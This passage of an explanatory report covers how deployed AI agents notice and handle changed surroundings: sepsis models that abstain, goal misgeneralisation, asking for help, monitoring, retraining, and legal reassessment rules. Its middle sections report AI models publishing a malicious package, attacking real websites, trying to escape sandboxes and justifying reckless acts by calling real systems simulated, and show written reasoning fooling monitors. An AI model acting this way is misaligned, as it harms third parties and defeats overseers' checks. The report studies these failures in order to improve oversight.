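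Testing the agent on both old and recent cases can separate these causes. If it does worse than before on the old cases in the unchanged copy, the agent has probably changed. If it does as well as before on the old cases but worse on recent ones, the cause is more likely in the hospital. Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, small differences aren't evidence of either.

The recent sample can be smaller than the original. The hospital could raise an alarm if it found eight or more delays in 200 recent cases. The alarm would go off about 3% of the time if nothing had changed, and about 97% of the time after the new blood test. But 200 cases are too few to detect a small rise in delays, and far too few to detect rare failures.

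The outcomes of recent cases are also not known yet. To learn which of last week's patients needed an urgent appointment, the hospital must either wait four weeks or ask doctors to judge the cases from the records. If the doctors rely on the laboratory's flag, they will make the same mistake as the agent. To avoid this, they would need to judge each case with the flag hidden, or order a second test for some patients.

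## Can an AI system recognise for itself that its situation is unfamiliar?

Monitors, trial runs and repeated tests all check an AI system from the outside, and most need many cases before they can raise an alarm. A system that recognised a single unfamiliar case could hold back before doing any harm. This is usually called abstention, where the system declines to decide or act and passes the case to a person or a safer procedure.

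### A sepsis model that can abstain

COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from 40 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. It first checks whether the record resembles those it was trained on. If not, it marks that hour "indeterminate" instead of giving a score.

The check is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how unusual a new case is compared with a reference set of old ones. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe these steps:

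1. COMPOSER gives less weight to older measurements. A fresh heart rate counts in full, while one from the day before might count about half.
2. It compresses the record into 40 numbers.
3. It measures how unusual these numbers are in two reference sets, one of cases with sepsis and one of cases without.
4. For each set, it calculates p, the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual as the new one.
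5. If p is above 0.05 for either set, COMPOSER gives a risk score. Otherwise it abstains.

The measure in the third step is

η_i = −Σ cos(H_i, H_j)

where H_i stands for the 40 numbers of one case and the sum covers every other case in the set. The cosine is 1 when two cases have the same pattern of numbers and falls as the patterns diverge, so a case that resembles few others has a high η.

Suppose each reference set holds 1,000 cases. If 30 of the septic cases and 20 of the non-septic cases are at least as unusual as a new patient, the two values of p are 0.03 and 0.02, and COMPOSER abstains. If 200 of the non-septic cases were at least as unusual, p for that set would be 0.20 and COMPOSER would give a score.

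Only about 5% of new cases would fail the comparison with a reference set if they came from the same population. COMPOSER abstained much more often than that when Shashikumar and colleagues tested it on three groups of intensive-care patients and three groups of emergency patients, from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The table gives the lowest and highest abstention rates among these groups.

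| Department | Hours without sepsis | Hours with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

These ranges include patients from the same hospital and years as the training data, so most of the abstentions can't be due to drift. A more likely cause is that the developers limited how many values could be missing from a reference case and how wrong the model's score for it could be. An ordinary patient with many missing values can therefore look unfamiliar. However, in the median group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours marked indeterminate.

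COMPOSER's AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953 in all six groups. With the alarm set to catch 80% of septic hours in the training data, precision ranged from 13% to 38%. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler network with the same inputs. But precision rose only from 23% to 24%, and it should have risen much more if both networks caught a similar share of cases. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of older measurements, so abstention may not account for the entire drop in false alarms.

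Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month, and updating the model if that share changes. But their own results show that a steady share doesn't guarantee steady accuracy. COMPOSER caught 70.5% of septic hours in Emory's emergency department, compared with 78% to 80% in San Diego's, though the share of indeterminate cases in those departments differed by only a few percentage points.

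The study's latest patients arrived in February 2020, just before COVID-19, so it can't show whether COMPOSER would have abstained during the change that led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. COMPOSER's check, like others that use only inputs, could also miss a change such as the invented laboratory's new blood test.

### What happened to patients

Two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in December 2022. When a patient's risk score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before the model was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after.

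While COMPOSER was in use, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model that allowed for the season, the severity of illness and other factors estimated that 11.4% would have died without it (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths. But the actual death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's estimate that the rate would otherwise have risen. The study wasn't randomised, and the fall was statistically significant at only one of the two sites.

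COMPOSER raised about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse, and nurses dismissed only 6% without a response. Few alerts may make staff more willing to act on each one, which would be an indirect benefit of abstention. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because it compared care with and without COMPOSER and didn't test a version that scored every patient.

To detect drift, San Diego's staff used abstention but also tracked the median of every input and regularly checked the model's recall and precision. They planned to retrain the model if its performance fell below set limits, but had not needed to when the study appeared.

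A case can also be familiar but hard to decide. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes an addition to COMPOSER for patients whose scores fall in a range where alarms are often wrong. For these patients, a language model considers 19 conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. This step addresses uncertainty about the answer, while the conformal check addresses unfamiliar inputs, about which a system can be confident and wrong.

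### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

COMPOSER compares whole records, but sometimes only one small detail of an agent's surroundings has changed. Researchers study this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies skilfully.

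This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a changed setting. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one its developers wanted. Moving the coin in some of the training levels made the failure less common, but developers can only use that remedy if they know in advance which detail will change.

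*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could notice that a coin had moved from its usual place in training and ask for help. The help came from a second agent trained on levels with moved coins. In one version, the first agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred action was unusually low compared with training. The agent collected more coins when it could ask for help, but using any of the five confidence measures to decide when to ask worked less well than asking at random moments. With these measures, the agent mostly asked when it reached the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

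The team then tried Deep SVDD, a more elaborate detector that learns a boundary around normal examples. It did best when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but even then it only matched asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to request help, this time on the changed levels. The first received the screen image and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It requested help less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and had learned to do so near ledges instead. During training the agent could succeed by going right. Its internal representation therefore probably didn't include the coin, so a program that relies on this representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

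In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports newer experiments in which the helper took over for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best: asking for help when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, and asking with a small fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and a method based on disagreement between several networks did no better than handing over whole levels at random. Disagreement had worked well on tissue images from a new hospital, but Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

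Confidence thresholds and Deep SVDD rank differently in the two sets of experiments, perhaps because the helper in the earlier set gave control back after each step. In both sets, asking for help at random moments was among the best methods, because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer and so has more chances to ask. With a 0.5% chance of asking at each step, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking for help, while one still stuck after 500 steps has a 92% chance of having asked.

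This works only if the wrong goal is harmless and leaves the agent stuck. If touching the wall killed the player, most of the requests would come too late. The hospital agent would never seem stuck, because it finishes the job at once when it gives an urgent patient an ordinary appointment.

### What a proof of safe learning requires

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster, and doesn't know which is which. It can't find out by trying them without risking disaster, but a mentor who knows could tell it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with such a mentor can learn safely even when some mistakes are permanent.

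At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it. The agent also occasionally asks at random.

The proof shows that regret (the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor) and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than T, the number of steps. As T increases, the average loss per step and the share of steps with a request therefore both approach zero.

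The result depends on several assumptions:

- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If L is a constant, the difference in the chance of avoiding disaster is at most L times the distance between the two situations.
- The agent can measure that distance exactly.
- A mentor is available at every step. The agent learns to do about as well as this mentor, which may not be very well.
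- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn.

Plaut calls exact measurement of distance unrealistic. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that ignores the coin would treat a level with a moved coin as familiar. The first assumption can also fail. After the laboratory's change, two identical records from different months can require different appointments, even though the distance between them is zero.

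An agent can also take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on requests for help grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that makes a million decisions would ask for help in up to 3% of them when n is 1, 53% when n is 10 and 93% when n is 100. These are worst cases, so an actual agent might ask less often. But the invented hospital's agent handles only 2,600 patients a year, and each patient's record contains far more than ten numbers.

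If there is no mentor, the agent can fall back on an action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Plaut describes a second proof, with Liaw, for this case. The agent starts with situations close to its training and gradually ventures further. The proof assumes that every new situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it covers a one-time change between training and use but not an environment that keeps changing.

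### Confidence and quitting in language models

Language models also attach probabilities to their answers. Plaut summarises a study of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for conversation were badly calibrated, but they still tended to give correct answers higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A confidence threshold could therefore separate many right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the threshold requires questions with known answers, though, and a threshold chosen in testing could be wrong once the environment changes.

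An agent's work involves many steps and rarely has a list of possible answers. Bonagiri, Plaut and others therefore tried the simpler approach of telling agents that they could quit. They ran 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, and another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17. A longer instruction, which told agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information about their situation, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

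Plaut notes that the experiment didn't test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may come from a general reminder to be safe. Because the benchmark contains risky tasks by design, it also can't show how often agents would quit ordinary work, or whether they would quit when a change in their surroundings left no visible sign of danger.

### Evidence that a model explained away

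The most detailed evidence on whether a language-model agent can recognise unexpected surroundings comes from the cybersecurity exercises that accidentally reached the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package.

Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the task, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as coming from real systems, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

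The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies were asked a question that the model wasn't asked during the task. The 79% figure also lacks a control. Good simulations look real, and if the copies gave the same answer for 79% of outputs from a sealed exercise, their judgement couldn't be used to tell the two situations apart. The comparison still shows that the model could interpret the same evidence very differently once it had a task and a long history of its own actions.

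In a second experiment, Anthropic restarted the run from chosen points, changed the evidence, let the model continue, and measured both what it said and what it did. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

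An explicit notice had much more effect. When the replays included one added line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the agent never continued with its original route for publishing the package. It still looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

Reminders also worked better when the model had read them more recently. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since then, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A warning at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore have little effect by the end, although the experiment didn't test reminders that old.

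Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company's website was real, but still interacted with it in 69% of replays because it wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack it. Adding a registration record that showed an established business only reduced this to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of those interactions involved only reading the site. A direct instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

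The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. But when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This supports the idea behind the quitting experiments and suggests that pressure to finish can affect how a model interprets its surroundings.

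Anthropic lists several limits to these methods. The edited runs don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and they begin after the model has already taken part of the harmful path. Other language models classified most of the results, and small changes in a question's wording changed the answers. Differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates would probably be lower in a fixed environment. In separate tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (its restricted working area), Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and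 Mythos 5.1 in none.

Training seems to explain part of the improvement. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of tasks that taught it to respect limits, including impossible tasks where the only correct response was to stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final version averaged 4.1 and the version with broader training averaged 2.8.

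### When a second AI reads the agent's reasoning

If an agent can reason its way to a mistaken view of its surroundings, its reasoning may also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran several monitors on records of the incidents. One used a language model to review whole runs afterwards, with or without access to the agent's reasoning. Another, from the company's coding product, judges each action before it happens. The table gives the share of actions that the monitors flagged or would have blocked.

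| Model in the incident | Review with reasoning | Review without reasoning | Check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% | About 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | No result given | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Nothing flagged | 7% |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. But hiding the reasoning also made it miss the research model's incident, because the harm wasn't obvious from the tool calls and results alone. The monitor had caught that incident only because the research model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it.

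One response is to run the monitor both with and without reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version does. On these records, that would have caught all three incidents. This is an inference from three cases that Anthropic used to examine its monitors, not a test on new ones. The results also include no false alarm rate for the version without reasoning.

A much simpler rule could also use the model's reasoning as an alarm, pausing the run the first time the model writes that it may be on the real internet, whatever it writes next. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences against automated sign-ups smelled "like the REAL internet". It dismissed the idea one action later and published the package around action 1,400. The rule would have paused the run more than 1,300 actions before that, so that someone could check the connection. Nobody has reported testing this rule. It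 might stop many properly sealed exercises, and it would miss an agent that never wrote down its doubts.

Raw evidence can also mislead a monitor, a second AI that checks the agent. If the hospital's booking tool replies "message saved" but actually sends the message, a monitor that reads only the reply will reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent. A monitor helps when the agent has misread accurate evidence, but if the evidence itself is wrong, somebody has to check the booking system directly.

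Some of the monitors that would have stopped the incidents were detecting attacks rather than a change of environment. Anthropic's cyberattack filters reacted to the instructions at the start of each run because these described an attack, and they flagged many actions before the models reached the internet. Such filters can prevent harm, but they give the same warning in a sealed exercise as on the open internet.

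### When a model suspects a test

Models can also mistake real systems for a test and behave worse as a result, as Mythos 5 did. Testers usually worry instead that an agent will behave well because it suspects a test. In the simulated version of the exercise, every harmful run included a stated belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 said the whole environment was fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or accounts on them as bots or actors.

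Anthropic thinks that training may encourage a model to believe it is in a simulation. Many training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so the belief is often correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used this belief to justify reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. That rate is low, but training involves a great many episodes.

The effect on a safety evaluation can be large. Suppose a model suspects a simulation in 60% of test runs and does harm in half of those, but never does harm when it believes its surroundings are real. The measured harm rate is 30%. If the model suspects a simulation in only 5% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 2.5%. If something about the real tasks makes them look artificial, the rate could be 30% or more. The model behaves by the same rule in each case, so the test result can't predict harm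 in use unless evaluators also know how often the model will mistake real work for a test.

The error is in the opposite direction for a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, as newer models may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. The same model could show both effects, acting more carefully in what looks like a test of its honesty and more recklessly in what looks like a hacking game with no real victims.

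More realistic tests would help, but Anthropic found them hard to build. Language models wrote the messages from the simulated people, who sometimes sounded like language models as a result. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were right when they concluded that such an exercise was fake. Anthropic can't tell how much of the remaining harm would also occur in a real setting.

Testers could also record whether the model believes it is being tested. If an agent says it suspects a test in 40% of test runs and 2% of ordinary ones, the two settings differ in a way that comparing tools, permissions and data wouldn't show. Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of this belief because models don't always write down what affects their decisions. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 at 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them, one tool found signs that the model also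 represented those surroundings as real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

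## What should happen when a departure is found, and who must act?

A failed trial booking, a statistical alarm or an agent's own report of uncertainty can each show that conditions have changed. Somebody must then decide how much of the agent's work to interrupt. Stopping everything can be unsafe, because patients still need appointments while the agent is off.

### Matching the response to the change

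An organisation can choose among several responses, and often needs more than one. The examples come from the invented hospital.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log the change | It can't plausibly affect a tested result | The booking tool writes dates in a new format |
| Investigate the cause | Nobody knows yet what the change affects | Searches of the calendar triple in a week |
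| Restrict permissions | One action is no longer safe, but the others are | An update lets the letter tool write to any address |
| Require approval | A person can catch the error before it takes effect | A new clinic refers children, whom the test didn't include |
| Stop the agent | Harm is continuing and nobody knows which actions cause it | Several patients' records reach strangers |
| Re-evaluate before resuming | The new conditions will last | The laboratory keeps its new blood test |

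Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written partly by staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, bases the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent has by design. When a monitor flags an anomaly, it should halt the agent or pass the case to a person. The report lists scheduling as a low-stakes task and anything that affects a person's health as a high-stakes one. The hospital agent's bookings fit both descriptions, so the hospital has to base its response on what would happen to the patient if a booking went wrong, rather than on the type of task.

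A restriction can apply to some of an agent's actions and leave the rest unchanged. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI: giving information, giving advice, acting after a person confirms, acting alone within set limits, and managing care adaptively. It assigns a level to each combination of task and action, and suggests withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it fail. The hospital could make the agent ask before it books while still letting it read records freely. Liu and Liu illustrate the scheme with documented systems and hypothetical cases, and say it still needs independent evaluation, including of whether different people would assign the same levels.

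### One update, from alarm to restart

Suppose the supplier updates the hospital's booking tool on a Monday night. The tool now only holds a slot until the patient confirms, and it no longer sends a letter. On Tuesday morning, the hospital makes its daily trial booking for a fictional patient, and no letter is sent.

The hospital first logs the failure and the time of the last successful trial, which was Monday morning. About ten real bookings fall between the two, and a clerk can phone those patients before anyone knows the cause. If the hospital ran the trial only once a week, the clerk might have to phone 50 patients.

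Next, somebody investigates why the letter is missing. The cause could be the tool, the mail system or a mistake in the fictional patient's address. Until they find the cause, the hospital withdraws the agent's permission to book. The agent can still read records and draft referral letters to specialists, because nothing suggests a fault in those tasks.

Requiring a clerk to approve each booking is less disruptive than stopping the agent, but it works only if the clerk checks what has changed. The agent's request looks the same as it did before the update, so a clerk who reads only the request will approve it, and the patient still won't be told. The clerk must also contact the patient. Stopping the agent completely would be right if the hospital found that the update was also moving existing appointments and couldn't tell which ones.

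The supplier then confirms that the change is permanent, and the hospital has the agent send its own letter asking each patient to confirm. This fixes the procedure, but safety now depends on how many patients confirm in time. The original test had 18 delays, so the hospital's limit allows 12 more per 1,000 patients. The agent will exceed that limit if more than 12 of the 80 flagged urgent patients (15%) lose their slots because they don't confirm.

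The hospital can't learn that percentage by rerunning the 1,000 past cases, because those patients never had to confirm anything. Live evidence comes slowly, since only about four such patients arrive each week. Even if only two of the first 40 failed to confirm over ten weeks, the true share could still be about 15%. The hospital could resume sooner if a clerk phoned every urgent patient who hadn't confirmed within a day. It wouldn't need to retest the agent's referral letters, which the update doesn't affect.

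Undoing the update would have been simpler, but only the supplier could do that. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends setting in advance the procedures for investigation, recalibration and rollback. It also recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance passes predefined limits. The hospital would need to agree on a rollback procedure with the supplier before an update goes wrong.

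### Why retraining is often the wrong first step

Retraining the agent on recent data, a common response when a model's results get worse, would not fix the problem with the booking tool. The agent still makes the right decisions, and the fault lies in what the tool does with them.

The laboratory's new blood test is a harder case because it does make the agent's decisions wrong. The agent relies on the laboratory's flag, and 68 urgent patients don't have one, so retraining the agent to use the flag differently wouldn't help it find them. The hospital has to get the old test back or give the agent other information, such as the blood results themselves.

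Retraining can also make a temporary fault worse. If a thermometer reads one degree too high and a model learns to allow for it, the model will underestimate every fever after a technician repairs the thermometer. The hospital would also have a new model that nobody had evaluated. And the hospital may lack the data to retrain quickly. According to Kopanitsa, sepsis labels based on diagnosis codes or chart reviews typically take days to weeks to arrive.

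*Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to show when retraining helps. It compares regularly retrained sepsis models with models left unchanged, using data from about 113,000 patient visits to four hospitals between 2018 and 2022. The table gives the AUROC at the end of the simulation for a model built from decision trees.

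| Change | Left alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Major event such as COVID-19 | 0.811 | 0.868 |
| Different mix of inputs | 0.853 | 0.874 |
| New definition of sepsis, with all old cases relabelled | 0.852 | 0.877 |

When the definition changed and the team retrained the model on a mix of old and new labels, it did worse than the original for most of the simulation. A hospital that didn't know about the new definition would mix the labels in the same way, so it needs to find the cause before it can retrain properly.

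For a neural network, though, retraining had mixed effects. Everyone on the team worked for Dascena, which sells a sepsis model, and the new definition only approximated the official one. The simulation still supports retraining when patients really have changed.

Hospitals usually can't retrain the language model behind an agent, so they rewrite its instructions instead. This has the same weakness as retraining, because an instruction to "always make sure the patient receives a letter" won't help if the agent has no way to send one.

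### When every case goes to a person at once

Most of these responses pass work to people, and a fallback that copes with occasional cases can fail when a change affects every case. Suppose the hospital's agent handles ten referrals a day and normally passes one of them to the clerks, who have time for four. When the hospital withdraws the agent's permission to book, all ten go to the clerks. Six are left over each day, or 30 after a five-day week. If the clerks take referrals in order, a patient referred at the end of that week waits seven or eight working days before a clerk makes the booking.

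The laboratory flags about one of the ten. If the clerks take flagged patients first, those patients get slots the same day and the others wait longer. This protects most urgent patients, but the backlog still grows by 30 a week until the hospital finds more staff or restores the agent.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that their requests came in a "concentrated spike". The requests backed up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

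Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was sensible on its own, but Waymo had far more cars by the time of this larger power cut, which made many of them send requests at once.

Independent accounts support the main points. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, and says the power cut affected up to 130,000 customers. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Operators might have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if remote helpers treat each car as a separate case, so more helpers alone might not have solved the problem.

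Waymo gives no figures for requests, available staff or waiting times, so outsiders can't work out how far demand exceeded capacity. The company also blames the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic signals.

Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests to human helpers, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often a helper's answer changed what the car would have done, which Waymo doesn't report. If helpers almost always agreed with the car, the checks caused delays without adding much safety.

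In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, and would be "derelict" if they didn't. An earthquake could cut the power, block roads and disrupt the phone network at the same time, so testing the cars on each problem separately would provide little evidence of how they would cope. The equivalent test for the hospital is a drill in which the agent is off for a whole day.

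### Alarms that people stop answering

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after receiving too many. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that having a person in the loop isn't enough when clinicians get too many outputs from a system or have too little time to question them.

Two of the sepsis models described earlier suggest that the number of alerts matters a lot. San Diego's nurses received few alerts and responded to almost all of them, while Michigan's nurses found a surge in alerts so burdensome that the hospital paused them. The models, hospitals and circumstances all differed, so this comparison can't show how many alerts are too many.

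People who investigate drift alarms probably respond in a similar way. With the 50 daily tests described earlier, the hospital would get about 50 false alarms in a month of 20 working days. If one real change occurs that month and the monitor catches it, only about 2% of the alarms are correct. At an hour per alarm, staff would need more than a week of full-time work to find that change.

The hospital can reduce this load by having a program log most alarms and alert a person only when the same signal raises one on two days in a row. If each day's data are independent, this cuts the false alarms from 50 a month to between two and three, but it delays alerts by at least a day. The rule suits gradual changes in the mix of patients. A new permission or a failed trial booking should reach a person immediately, because such alarms are rarely due to chance.

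A hospital also needs to know whether its reviewers catch errors. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient safety organisation ECRI, gave the example of a clinician who has to look at an X-ray that an AI has interpreted. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) points out that a brief glance doesn't tell the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors. User feedback may also be hard to collect. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

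### What organisations do at present

Available evidence suggests that few organisations have a complete system for noticing and handling such changes. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of US hospitals surveyed were using AI imaging tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration in 2022, and few of those hospitals tested or monitored the tools comprehensively. The survey covers only imaging and predates most language-model agents.

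A more recent review, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), covered 12 studies of clinical AI in use. It reports that nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. That goes further than the finding, because a hospital may oversee a system without describing the oversight in a paper. The sample is also small. Even if up to about 22% of all such projects reported formal oversight, a random sample of 12 might include none of them.

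Research on medical agents has paid even less attention to drift. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) covers 49 studies of language-model agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. One study partly implemented drift detection and mitigation, and the other 48 didn't implement it at all. A full rating required a system to detect shifts, for instance with statistical tests on incoming data, and respond to them, for instance by changing its prompts or retraining. An agent that only learned from varied examples could earn a partial rating.

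The result means that a hospital that builds an agent from this research will usually have to add drift detection itself. It doesn't show that 98% of medical agents in hospitals lack monitoring. Many of these agents were research systems, which may never have run long enough to drift, and a hospital could monitor an agent from outside, which a paper about the agent's design might not mention.

The NIST report on monitoring helps explain why practice is so patchy. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Participants asked how to detect when a model becomes stale, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or corrective action. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a plan, an organisation could respond slowly to alarms even if its monitor is excellent. The report collects experts'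 views, so it can't show how common each problem is.

Fragmented logs were another problem. In the invented hospital, the agent's log records a successful call to the booking tool, the tool's log records a held slot, and the mail system's log has no entry. Each log looks normal on its own, so somebody has to compare all three for the same patient to find the fault. The hospital can make this easier by giving each booking a reference number that every system records. If the supplier keeps the tool's log on its own servers, the hospital also needs permission to read it.

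### Which changes legally require a new assessment?

Legal rules on reassessment mostly concern changes that a manufacturer makes to its own product. In the United States, a company that significantly changes an authorised medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again. Since 2022, the law has let it instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

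The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. After release, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, and must suspend use and tell the provider if they have reason to think a system presents a risk. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, for which the Act originally set a date of August 2027.

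The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to having developers check whether an evaluation still applies. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, who send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They agree to update the report when they have grounds to believe that their reasons for accepting those risks no longer hold. Such grounds include giving the model new tools, a material change in how people use it, a serious incident, and developments that undermine the external validity of its evaluations.

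The hospital's booking tool illustrates the gap between these rules. The last column applies only if each rule covers the agent or its underlying model.

| Rule | What triggers reassessment | Would the booking tool's update trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation and change control plans | A significant change to the device that no authorised plan covers | Probably not, because the agent hasn't changed |
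| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of the system | Probably not, though the monitoring duties would still apply |
| EU code of practice | Material doubt about the reasons for accepting the model's risks | No, because the code concerns large-scale risks and this affects one hospital |

The update could leave every new patient uninformed without requiring anyone to repeat the safety evaluation. Monitoring duties are therefore more useful than reassessment rules for changes in an agent's surroundings, provided the monitoring covers those surroundings. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes technical monitoring of inputs and software updates, clinical monitoring of errors and how often doctors override the system, and organisational monitoring of training and uses outside the instructions. Only a check of the booking tool itself, or of whether patients know about their appointments,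 would catch this update.

In November 2026 Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. He gave no timetable or contract value, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI has extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Such a network could reveal that the same update had caused problems in several hospitals, but only after someone at each one had noticed.

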